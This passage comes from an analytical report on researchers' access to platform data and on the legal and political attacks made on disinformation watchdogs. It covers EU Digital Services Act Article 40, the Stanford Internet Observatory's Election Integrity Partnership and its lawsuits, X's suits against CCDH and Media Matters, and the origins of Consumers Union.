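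Other gaps remain under the newer rules:

- The library does not include Stories, which disappear from Instagram after a day.
- It drops posts that users or moderators have removed, and researchers must delete their own copies. Posts that broke Meta's rules are therefore among the hardest to study.
- Researchers cannot look up a post by its web address, so they may struggle to find a harmful post that someone has reported to them.
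- Instagram sent the browser 236 data fields for one post, and the library returned 100. The missing fields seem to include fact-checking labels and signs that Instagram had limited a post's reach, but Bekavac and Mayer had to guess this from the fields' names.

### Europe's legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers access to data. Article 40 of the act covers research on "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and sets different rules for publicly visible data and data that only the company holds.

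| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, view counts | Reports from users, internal moderation guidelines |
| Who may apply | Researchers at universities or non-profits | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation, inside or outside the EU |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |
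| In operation since | 2023 | October 2025 |

According to the European Commission (2025), applicants for public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and ask only for what their research needs. Vetting for non-public data is much stricter. Applicants can file with their own national regulator, but the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. For Meta and TikTok, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

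If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the platform can then seek changes, ask for mediation or appeal, and the regulator can later withdraw access. The Commission enforces the data-access duty on the largest services and can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. It added ChatGPT to the list of these services as a search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so researchers can now request data from OpenAI under the same rules.

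### The first years of Article 40

On 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of seven criteria. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, admit that some of this was their own fault. They did not prove that they were eligible researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had prepared the application like a research grant bid, but concluded that it was a legal procedure that needed a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officers.

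Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official told Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that no researcher had yet obtained any data, although he thought the process was improving. In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators had still not approved any applications, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

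Access to public data has gone better but depends heavily on the platform. According to Bruns, a Berlin tracker of applications shows that X rejected about three-quarters of them, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. Researchers report these results themselves, so the tracker may miss many cases. Democracy Reporting International found that X's review can take more than eight months.

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had burdened researchers with cumbersome procedures and left them with incomplete or unreliable data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. On 30 November 2026 it accepted several legally binding commitments from Meta on reporting illegal posts and appealing moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify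 reporting illegal content*). More than two and a half years after the proceedings began, it had still not announced a final decision on Meta's treatment of researchers.

### Whether a legal right solves the problem

The best evidence that the law has helped is that Meta twice lowered the Content Library's follower threshold, both times after the Commission had opened proceedings and the second time only weeks after the provisional findings. In Bekavac and Mayer's sample, the share of posts from eligible accounts rose from 51 to 97.5 percent. The timing does not prove that the law caused the changes, but Meta had a stronger reason to widen access than Facebook had in 2021, when ignoring researchers risked little more than bad publicity. The law did not stop Meta from closing CrowdTangle, however, even though the duty to share public data was already in force.

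So far, the right to access non-public data has shifted the problem to eligibility and delay. Some of these obstacles will probably ease as regulators publish guidance and applicants stop making avoidable mistakes. Goanta and Iamnitchi defend a high burden of proof, because the data can be extremely sensitive. A more lasting difficulty is that applicants must specify data they have never seen. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that researchers may not know enough to do this precisely, and Weller called the catalogues that platforms must publish to help them "highly superficial". Large universities can cope with a failed application much more easily than a group the size of AlgorithmWatch.

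Platforms have had little chance to litigate these requests, since they cannot contest a request that no regulator has approved. But large companies have already fought other parts of the Act. Amazon won a court order delaying its duty to publish information about its advertisers, but a higher court overturned it. Peers notes that courts have not settled whether private parties, which would include researchers, can sue a platform for breaking the Act or must wait for the Commission to act.

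Article 40 would probably not have protected either of the projects that Facebook confronted in 2021. The NYU team was studying American elections, and the Act covers risks within the EU. AlgorithmWatch was studying Instagram in Europe and could now ask for public posts. But its findings came from the order in which Instagram showed posts to particular volunteers, and Article 40 does not protect people who donate their own feeds. According to Democracy Reporting International, the Commission thinks researchers should be able to collect public data automatically, including by scraping. Meta's terms still forbid this without its approval, so a small watchdog that repeated the 2020 experiment would again have to decide whether it could afford to go to court.

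## The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory got on much better with the platforms than the outside researchers Facebook had stopped by cutting off their data. Its most damaging opponents were politicians and activists who accused it of helping the government censor Americans. Alex Stamos, a former Silicon Valley cybersecurity executive, founded it at Stanford University in June 2019 to study how people misuse the internet, propose remedies and train students. Two professors oversaw it, but Stamos and a small staff ran it. The observatory studied covert propaganda campaigns and child sexual abuse material online, and published a peer-reviewed journal on online safety.

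### How the Election Integrity Partnership worked

The Observatory's best-known project, the Election Integrity Partnership, began with four Stanford students who had been volunteer interns at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps protect election systems from hackers. *The Long Fuse* (2021), the project's final report, explains that local officials could turn to CISA about hacking but had nobody to assess false claims about their polling places. No federal agency had authority over election falsehoods that Americans themselves spread.

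On 26 July 2020, 100 days before the presidential election, the Observatory and three other groups formed the Election Integrity Partnership to fill this gap. The others were the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the social media analytics firm Graphika, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They looked for misleading information about how to vote, attempts to scare people away from the polls, encouragement to commit voting fraud, and claims that undermined the results on false or misleading grounds, but they did not cover attacks on candidates' character.

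About 120 analysts, many of them students, worked in shifts. Each case went through four steps:

1. Someone opened a "ticket", a case file in project-management software. The Partnership's own analysts opened 79 percent of them. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that forwards reports from state and local election officials, opened 16 percent. The rest came from outside bodies, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, the Democratic National Committee and the civil rights group NAACP.
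2. A junior analyst checked that the case was in scope, archived the posts and looked for an outside fact-check.
3. A senior analyst traced where the claim had started and how far it had spread.
4. A manager decided whether to keep watching, publish something, consult election officials or tag the platform, whose staff could then read the ticket and decide what to do.

In October 2020, for example, a civil society group sent in a well-meant Facebook post with voting advice that was wrong in some states. A junior analyst found that other users were copying it word for word. A senior analyst tagged Facebook and Twitter, and a manager alerted the Center for Internet Security so that election officials would know.

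The Partnership handled 639 tickets within its scope between 3 September and 19 November, 142 of them on election day. Almost three-quarters of the tickets concerned claims that undermined the results. The Partnership tagged Twitter on 220 tickets, Facebook on 158, Google on 46 and TikTok on 40. On 7 December its researchers ran a program that visited the 4,832 web addresses in the tickets. Platforms had labelled 21 percent of them and put 1 percent behind a warning. Another 13 percent had disappeared, and 65 percent showed no sign of action.

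These figures describe what happened to the posts but don't measure the Partnership's effect. The program could not tell whether the platform or the user had removed a post, whether the platform would have acted anyway, or whether it had quietly shown a post to fewer people.

### The critics' case

The First Amendment bars the federal government from suppressing lawful speech, and many false claims about elections are lawful. The critics argue that if officials may not order a platform to remove such a post, they may not have a university request the removal on their behalf.

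In November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, released a staff report on the Partnership along with data from its tickets. In its announcement, reprinted in Highland County Press as *New report details how Feds partnered with universities to censor Americans' speech*, the committee said that CISA and the Global Engagement Center had coordinated with Stanford and others to create the Partnership in order to censor Americans. The most awkward document for the researchers was an internal e-mail from 31 July 2020, which Fox News reported was written by a director at the Digital Forensic Research Lab. According to the Maine Wire, the director wrote that the Partnership had begun "at the request of DHS/CISA" (DHS is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent) and that the two were in weekly contact.

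Critics could also draw on the Partnership's own report. According to it, the Partnership's leaders presented their plan to CISA on 9 July, before the launch, and government partners commented on some tickets alongside platform staff. Critics also complain that the project targeted one political side. InfluenceWatch, which catalogues their charges, found no evidence of collusion with a government agency but noted that most of the flagged web addresses came from right-of-centre sources.

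America First Legal, a group run by Stephen Miller, a former adviser to Donald Trump, went further in its lawsuit, calling the research "probably the largest mass-surveillance and mass-censorship program in American history". The group also said in its publicity that the Partnership had tracked 22 million Twitter posts as misinformation.

### The researchers' reply

Stanford answered in December 2023 with a brief to the Supreme Court. Stanford University's *Stanford files amicus brief in Murthy v. Missouri* argues that a university does not become part of the government by talking to it, and that researchers have their own First Amendment right to tell a company that a post seems to break its rules. It compares these notices to letters asking an editor for a correction, which the editor can ignore. It also says that 22 million was a count, made after the election, of all tweets that mentioned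 the ten most viral stories. The Partnership had flagged 4,784 unique addresses. These included posts from both parties, but prominent accounts that backed Trump's false claims about the election had made more false statements than others.

Stanford was less convincing about the government's role. It said neither CISA nor its parent department was involved in creating the Partnership, yet the final report says the founders assembled the coalition "in consultation with CISA", following an idea from CISA's interns. Stanford also said the project had received no federal money for its election research, while the final report acknowledges that the National Science Foundation partly supported some researchers who contributed. Still, consulting an agency is different from acting at its request, and the e-mail is only second-hand evidence of what CISA wanted. A Trump appointee ran CISA in 2020,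 so the agency is unlikely to have sponsored a plot against Trump's supporters.

The critics have therefore shown that the researchers and the agencies worked closely together, but not that officials chose which posts to flag or that platforms felt obliged to obey. The complaint about the researchers' judgement is harder to answer. The Partnership's scope included claims of fraud with "inaccurate or missing evidence", so a claim did not have to be proved false to qualify. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42 percent of tickets. Some of the others concerned threats of violence, which nobody can fact-check, but many must have rested on the analysts' own view of political speech. Besides publishing its findings, the Partnership asked companies to consider acting on particular people's posts, which gave those people a grievance that readers of CPSR's reports never had.

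### What the courts decided

The two main cases depended on standing, the rule that people may sue in federal court only over an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy.

In May 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials. The users included Jim Hoft, who runs the news website The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against COVID-19 restrictions. On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty issued a broad order restricting officials' contact with social media platforms and barring Stanford from "working" with the government. That September the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the part about Stanford. The court found that officials had coerced or significantly encouraged companies to suppress speech, and it therefore kept a narrower ban on that conduct.

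In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), the Supreme Court threw out the narrower ban as well, by six votes to three. The Court required the plaintiffs to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to something a government defendant did. They could not, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the officials' contacts started. The majority accepted that officials had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but did not decide whether that was lawful. The three dissenters saw "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by senior officials, a phrase the Louisiana Attorney General later quoted in support of the state's case.

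The Trump administration settled with the states in March 2026. According to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the settlement bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA from threatening to punish social media companies unless they suppress protected speech. The agencies may still give companies information to use as they wish. The decree does not bind universities, but Stanford had described the Partnership's notices in much the same way, so even a settlement between the critics and a sympathetic government left that kind of contact lawful.

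America First Legal had meanwhile sued the researchers directly, in May 2023, on behalf of Hines and Hoft. The defendants in *Hines v. Stamos* included Stanford, Stamos, the Observatory's research manager Renée DiResta, and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington. Because the plaintiffs sought damages for past harm, they did not have to show that future restrictions were likely, but they still had to link a past restriction to the researchers. In December 2024 Doughty allowed them to demand evidence from the defendants, a decision America First Legal celebrated in *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory*.

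The evidence did not support the plaintiffs' claims, and Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (Techdirt, 2026) quotes him as writing that "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar" about Hines. *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Hines's posts appeared in a single ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. Nineteen tickets contained Gateway Pundit material, and the Partnership passed some of these to platforms, in one case hours after Facebook had labelled the post. Nothing connected the researchers to Twitter's suspension of Hoft in February 2021.

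Hines appealed, and on 24 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her lawsuit for lack of standing. Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Hines's argument relied on the timing of the removal. On 8 September 2020 the Democratic National Committee sent the Partnership more than 200 web pages and posts, including one of hers, and the next day Facebook removed a different post of hers, about masks. The judges found that timing alone was not enough to connect the Partnership to the removal, since the records showed no communication between the Partnership and Facebook about her. They did not consider whether a Louisiana court had authority over the defendants.

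DiResta regards these rulings as the collapse of the whole censorship theory, but they concern only two plaintiffs' posts and do not settle when a university's work with officials might count as government action. They are still meaningful evidence against the theory, because America First Legal chose its plaintiffs and could demand the defendants' records, yet could not trace one restriction on either plaintiff to a programme that had supposedly censored millions of posts. This evidence would be somewhat weaker if, as DiResta says, Hines was chosen because her address put the case before a sympathetic judge.

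Judges also dismissed two smaller suits. One, dismissed in 2022, was a defamation claim by the activist group Project Veritas against both universities over a Partnership blog post. The other, *Dressen v. Flaherty*, concerned COVID-19 posts and included Stanford defendants. Goldman's *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)* indicates that this second dismissal may not be permanent.

### What it cost to win

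Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported in June 2024 that the suits had forced Stanford to spend millions of dollars defending its staff and students. *Hines v. Stamos* then continued for more than two years. In *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, DiResta (2026) complains that America First Legal will face no consequences for bringing the case. The case fits the definition of a SLAPP well, regardless of what America First Legal expected to find.

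Jordan's committee added to the burden without having to win in court. It subpoenaed documents from Stanford and other universities. According to Platformer, the requests covered undergraduates and graduate students, and the committee published their names. Michigan Public's *A major disinformation research team's future is uncertain after political attacks* reports that researchers spent significant time answering lawyers and congressional staff. Starbird told the committee in an interview that the threats she received would have made her give up the work if she had children. DiResta also received threats after Doughty's July 2023 order, which attributed to her a remark she says she never made. She did not feel able to correct him publicly because he was the judge in her own case.

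Jackson (2024), in *What the Fate of the Stanford Internet Observatory Means for Disinformation Research*, found that although only about a dozen researchers had been sued, some other academics held back finished work after their universities warned that the schools might not cover their legal costs. Foundations responded by paying for a fund, advised by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that gives such researchers free legal help.

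### Why the Observatory shrank

Stamos left his post as director in November 2023. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed DiResta's contract, that another contract had expired, and that others on the eight-person team had been told to look for work elsewhere. The group would do no more research on elections. In Platformer's view, the university had decided that the laboratory was more trouble than it was worth. Jordan claimed credit, posting "Free speech wins again!" DiResta wrote in 2026 that Stanford had closed the Observatory because of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure.

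In an update on its website, the Stanford Internet Observatory denied that the university had shut it down or dismantled it because of outside pressure. It did have a funding problem, because its founding grants would soon run out. It said that Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons and that the work on child safety, the journal and an annual research conference would continue under Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication.

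None of these witnesses is neutral, since DiResta lost her job, Jordan wanted a victory, and Stanford would not want to look as if it had given in. But the two explanations, expired funding and political pressure, are compatible. A fixed-term grant runs out whether or not anybody sues, but political attacks make it harder to replace. Michigan Public cites a Washington Post report that the Observatory had struggled to raise money in an increasingly hostile climate. A foundation would have had to consider that its grant might pay for answering subpoenas, and the people who would normally write the applications were busy with lawyers. Stanford could have covered a gap from its own funds, but it had already spent millions on the group's defence.

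Jackson's interviews suggest that the pressure worked mainly through universities. Funders and researchers told him that foundations had not abandoned the subject, but cautious institutions were declining to raise money for it. He therefore blames Stanford more than the donors or the activists. His view is plausible, although people in the field could not see how Stanford made its decision.

The child safety work survived, but the election work, which had attracted the attacks, did not. Political pressure probably contributed a good deal to this, though Hancock's own research on online harm and the journal's separate grant from the Omidyar Network could explain part of it. Stanford's denial could still be accurate if no one at the university decided to close the group because of the attacks, and the university just did not rescue it when its grants ran out. A list of the grants the Observatory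 applied for and the reasons funders refused would do much to settle the question.

### The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public

The University of Washington, the Partnership's other university member, came under similar attack but continued its work. Project Veritas also sued the university, Starbird was a defendant in *Hines v. Stamos*, and Jordan's committee questioned her. In June 2024 she told GeekWire (2024) that about 20 researchers at the Center for an Informed Public were working on online rumours and tracking false claims about that year's election as they emerged.

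| | Stanford Internet Observatory | Center for an Informed Public |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | June 2019 | December 2019 |
| Who ran it | Staff, under faculty oversight | Faculty members who had founded it |
| Funders named in 2021 | Craig Newmark Philanthropies, Hewlett Foundation | The same two, plus the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation; federal grants for some researchers |
| Position in June 2024 | Leaders gone, election work ended | Election work continuing |

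Leadership is the most obvious difference. Starbird, the Center's director, is a professor at the university, so her job did not depend on the Center's next grant. Stanford could end DiResta's role by letting her contract lapse. After Stamos left, the Observatory passed to a professor who already had a laboratory and a research agenda, and its work moved towards his interests.

The Center also had more sources of money. Both groups relied on Newmark and Hewlett in 2021, so Washington would also have suffered if those foundations had cut back generally. But the Center had other funders, and its researchers had federal grants, although such grants are open to political attack.

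Institutional backing is harder to compare. Stanford paid for years of litigation and defended the researchers before the Supreme Court, but DiResta complains that it would not also defend them in public. The University of Washington gave Starbird one of its most prestigious faculty awards that June, which was at least a public sign of support.

One pair of cases cannot show which of these differences mattered, because they all favored the Center. Stanford also faced heavier attacks. It led the Partnership, employed two of the best-known defendants, and appeared in the name of the group that critics attacked most often, so the Center might have shrunk too if it had been the main target. GeekWire's report dates from the month in which Stanford's team broke up, so it shows that the Center outlasted the Observatory's election work, but not how it fared after 2024.

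## Lawsuits against the Center for Countering Digital Hate and Media Matters

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and Media Matters for America are American non-profits that criticised X, formerly Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Activists had sued the Stanford researchers, but X itself sued these two groups in 2023, claiming that their reports had driven away advertisers. A judge dismissed the case against CCDH within eight months. The main case against Media Matters was still going in 2026, and by then the group had laid off staff.

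### Suing a critic without suing for libel

A company that sues for libel must show that the critic published something false. A company as prominent as X usually also has to show that the critic knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The critic can demand the company's records to prove that the report was true.

Other legal claims do not depend on whether the report is true. Anyone who opens an account accepts the platform's terms of service, which often forbid scraping (copying data from a website with automated tools). A researcher who scrapes may therefore break a contract even if every figure she publishes is correct. A company can also claim that the critic interfered with its contracts with others, such as a data supplier, or broke a law against hacking. These claims have ordinary uses, such as stopping a rival from copying a company's database. But they substitute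 for a libel claim when the company seeks damages for business it lost because people read the report.

Many American states have anti-SLAPP statutes, which help defendants end lawsuits like these early. The law firm O'Melveny (2025) explains that California's has two steps. First, the defendant must show that the claim arises from protected conduct, such as speech on a public issue. Then the plaintiff must show that it will probably win. If it cannot, the judge strikes the claim and the plaintiff pays the defendant's legal fees.

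Many states have anti-SLAPP laws, which help defendants get lawsuits over their speech dismissed early. Congress has never passed a federal version, and federal courts disagree about whether defendants can use the state laws. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allows defendants to use them against state-law claims. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, decided in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019) that defendants cannot use the Texas statute in federal court. A plaintiff who can sue in either San Francisco or Fort Worth can therefore deny the critic this protection by suing in Fort Worth.

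California's protection has also weakened. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to strike a claim, according to *Ninth Circuit Removes Right to Immediate Appeal* (Turner, Laidman and colleagues, 2025). A critic who loses that motion may now have to pay for the rest of the case before a higher court reviews the ruling.

### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

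X complained about three CCDH publications. The first, from March 2021, attributed almost two-thirds of the anti-vaccine content on social media to twelve people. The second, from November 2022, disputed Musk's claim that hate speech on the platform had fallen. The third, from February 2023, estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated would earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

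CCDH had collected posts for the third report with a scraping program. X also alleged that CCDH had repeatedly used a login belonging to the European Climate Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, to search X's data on Brandwatch, a commercial service that analyses social media. X said at least eight advertisers paused their spending after reading the reports, and estimated its losses at tens of millions of dollars or more.

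Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California threw out all the claims against the Center for Countering Digital Hate on 25 March 2024. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote in the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024).

| Claim | What X alleged | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | CCDH scraped the site, which the terms of service forbid | CCDH could not have foreseen the advertising losses when it accepted the terms in 2019 |
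| Federal anti-hacking law | CCDH used someone else's login to reach X's data | X showed no technological harm, such as corrupted files, and the servers were Brandwatch's |
| Interference with contract, and inducing a breach (two claims) | CCDH caused Brandwatch to break its promise to keep X's data secure | CCDH did not get Brandwatch to do anything, and X's losses came from CCDH's speech |

Contract law normally limits damages to losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the agreement. When this agreement was made in 2019, the pandemic had not begun, and Musk had not bought the company or restored tens of thousands of banned accounts. X's lawyers also conceded that X had alleged no damages from the scraping alone. Breyer concluded that X wanted compensation for damage to its reputation without having to prove libel. He refused to let X rewrite the contract claim, partly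 because he suspected that X wanted to make CCDH spend more on its defence.

The ruling was a narrower victory for researchers than it looks. Breyer did not decide whether CCDH had broken its contract, whether a ban on scraping for research is lawful, or whether CCDH could use the borrowed login. He also wrote that the law does not stop big companies from suing small non-profits if their claims are otherwise sound. A platform that owned the servers and had to repair them after an intrusion would have a better case under the anti-hacking law.

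X later changed its terms in ways that could help it in future lawsuits. Since November 2024, the terms have sent disputes to courts in Texas. They also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the rules by viewing or collecting more than a million in a day, which makes that cost foreseeable. Most small watchdogs collect far fewer posts, so the change of court probably matters more to them.

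X appealed, arguing that Breyer had turned its "vanilla" contract and interference claims into a libel claim it had never made, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). In a brief for civil liberties groups, EFF (2024) argued that journalists and researchers need scraping to hold powerful companies to account. The appeal judges seemed sceptical of X at the hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026, more than three years after X sued.

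### X against Media Matters

Media Matters is a liberal group in Washington that monitors the American media for misinformation. In November 2023 its reporter Eric Hananoki published examples of ads from Apple, Bravo, IBM and other brands appearing beside white nationalist and antisemitic posts on X. Several big companies paused their advertising on X. Musk called the report a "fraudulent attack" and promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", according to the San Antonio Current. Within days, X sued Media Matters and Hananoki in Fort Worth, although its headquarters were then in San Francisco.

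This time X did allege falsehood, in a claim of business disparagement. It said Media Matters had contrived the test by using an account that followed only extremists and large brands, then refreshing the page until the advertisements it wanted appeared. By X's figures, almost no one else had seen those brands' advertisements beside those posts.

If X's description is right, the report showed that such pairings could happen but gave a poor idea of how often they did. The possibility alone could still matter to an advertiser, particularly since X's chief executive had said that brands were protected from this risk. The dispute is therefore about what the report led readers to believe. Media Matters could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing the account's settings and the number of pages it had loaded.

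In August 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's lawsuit against Media Matters. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not mean that he believed X. Robertson pointed out in *Judge who owns Tesla stock greenlights X lawsuit against critics* that O'Connor had a financial interest in Tesla, another of Musk's companies. Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Ridiculous SLAPP Suit Gets Green Light from Partisan Judge* (2024), which was openly hostile to X, argued that the decision had in effect handed Musk a win. The decision did expose Media Matters to the costly exchange of evidence that CCDH had escaped.

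Media Matters might have been able to move X's suit out of Texas, because X's earlier terms of service sent disputes to San Francisco. But it did not invoke that clause until X had been pursuing Media Matters for 15 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). The Texas court held that Media Matters had waived any right to move the case. The Fifth Circuit ordered reconsideration of the request in July 2025, but the suit was still in Texas the following spring.

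The delay also hurt Media Matters abroad, where X had brought further suits in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge had blocked them, but in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit lifted the block because Media Matters had waited too long. Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars fighting X, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025). In April 2026 the Texas court ordered the group to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). The order could harm the group beyond its legal expenses, because its staff already face Musk's public anger.

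### Governments take up the dispute

Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, opened an investigation of Media Matters in November 2023, and Missouri's attorney general followed. Paxton argued that Media Matters' articles about X were designed to mislead consumers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that his demand for documents was retaliation for protected speech. In a passage quoted by Media Matters, the judges called the record "utterly devoid of evidence" for his accusation. The ruling concerned Paxton's demand, so it does not bind the Texas court hearing X's suit. Media Matters also won an injunction against Missouri.

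In May 2025 the FTC also demanded Media Matters' budgets and the data and code behind its studies of online advertising (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was concerned that advertisers had colluded to boycott platforms and that such boycotts could threaten the free exchange of ideas. The general concern was legitimate, because competitors who agree to a boycott can break antitrust law, but the demand did not identify a law that Media Matters might have broken. X's suit over the alleged boycott, against advertisers including Nestlé and Shell, failed in March 2026 because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers.

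Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand in August 2025, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, said it is "almost unheard of" for a court to stop an agency's demand before the agency tries to enforce it. In October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending her order. The majority left the FTC free to prove later that it would have sent the demand anyway, for reasons other than retaliation.

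On 16 April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. In May the agency confirmed that Media Matters was not a target and agreed never to send the group a substantially similar demand. Media Matters called the outcome a "complete and total victory" (Media Matters (2026)). That is a fair description of the dispute over the demand, although the appeals court never gave a final ruling.

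The settlement may still reduce the influence of watchdogs. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), the three agencies can no longer steer clients' spending based on views about the accuracy or ethics of news outlets unless a client explicitly asks. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, had received a similar demand from the FTC. It handed over more than 41,000 pages and attended at least ten work sessions before going to court. Media Matters sued after about five weeks and had its injunction within three months.

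On 23 December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and four Europeans, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, over what the US government called online censorship. Ahmed is a British citizen and a permanent US resident. Arab News' *Judge grants injunction blocking US from detaining British anti-disinformation activist* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the five could be deported because he considered their presence potentially harmful to American foreign policy.

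CCDH does press platforms to remove users, so the complaint about its aims has some basis. But Stanford's defence of its researchers also applies to CCDH, whose requests were speech that platforms could ignore. Ahmed sued on 24 December, arguing that the government was violating his rights to free speech and due process. Early the next morning Judge Vernon Broderick temporarily barred officials from arresting or detaining him, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). The order let Ahmed stay in the country while the case went ahead, but did not settle whether Rubio's grounds were lawful.

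### Why Media Matters lost more

| | CCDH | Media Matters |
|---|---|---|
| Where X sued | California | Texas, Ireland, Singapore |
| First major ruling | Dismissed after eight months | Allowed to proceed after nine months |
| Latest known stage | X's appeal, argued in 2026 | Exchange of evidence in Texas |
| Government action | Attempt to deport its chief executive | Demands from Texas, Missouri and the FTC |
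| Known cost | No reliable figure | Millions of dollars, by its own account; layoffs in 2024 |

The courts have mostly sided with both groups, but the rulings have undone little of the damage. California's anti-SLAPP law should let CCDH recover legal fees for the claims Breyer struck, if his ruling survives the appeal. Media Matters cannot use an anti-SLAPP law to recover its costs in the Texas suit, and its wins against the FTC did not reverse its layoffs.

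The choice of court accounts well for the costs Media Matters has faced since August 2024, but less well for the layoffs. Robertson's report on O'Connor's ruling already mentioned the layoffs, so they happened before the exchange of evidence could have become expensive. Moving the case to California might not have ended it quickly either. A federal judge there must also assume that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true when an anti-SLAPP motion challenges only a claim's legal sufficiency, and X had alleged that the test was rigged.

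Insurance could have made a large difference to both groups' legal costs. Policies for publishers commonly pay to defend a claim over something they published, but may not pay for a publisher to sue a government, which is how Media Matters stopped official investigations of it. It is not known what insurance either group had, or whether either had enough savings to pay lawyers without cutting staff.

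X also put pressure on donors in both cases. It sued the European Climate Foundation alongside CCDH and left room in its complaint for unnamed "supporters and funders", a part that Breyer dismissed as vague. In Texas, O'Connor ordered Media Matters to disclose information about its donors, but the Fifth Circuit put that order on hold in October 2024. The order came after the layoffs, so donors' fears could have contributed to them only if the lawsuit alone had already made donors nervous. Whether it had is unclear, because Media Matters told its staff and the press little about its fundraising.

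The number of simultaneous legal fights is a more convincing explanation. Before the layoffs, Media Matters was already defending itself against X and suing two state attorneys general, while CCDH faced only one lawsuit, from X. Media Matters did not choose most of those fights, but it did choose to wait 15 months before invoking the San Francisco clause, and so lost its best chance of bringing X's suits together in one court.

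## Consumers Union: a watchdog that survived

Consumers Union, now called Consumer Reports, is an American non-profit that has tested consumer products and published ratings since 1936. Like Media Matters, it has faced hostile government investigators and long lawsuits from companies it criticised, but it has kept up its main work throughout. In the year to May 2025 it took in $244 million, most of it from sales to members.

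### A strike at Consumers' Research

Stuart Chase and Frederick Schlink founded an earlier group, Consumers' Research, in 1929, after their book *Your Money's Worth* persuaded many readers that somebody should test products for shoppers. In 1935 some of its employees tried to form a trade union, Schlink fired three of them, and a strike followed. Arthur Kallet, an engineer who had written a popular book with Schlink about dangerous foods and medicines, left and founded Consumers Union with Colston Warne, an economist at Amherst College.

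New York State granted Consumers Union its charter in February 1936. The charter allowed it to inform consumers and "maintain laboratories", according to Consumer Reports' *Policies And Financials*. The first issue of its magazine compared Grade A with Grade B milk, according to Radford (2026), the organisation's current president.

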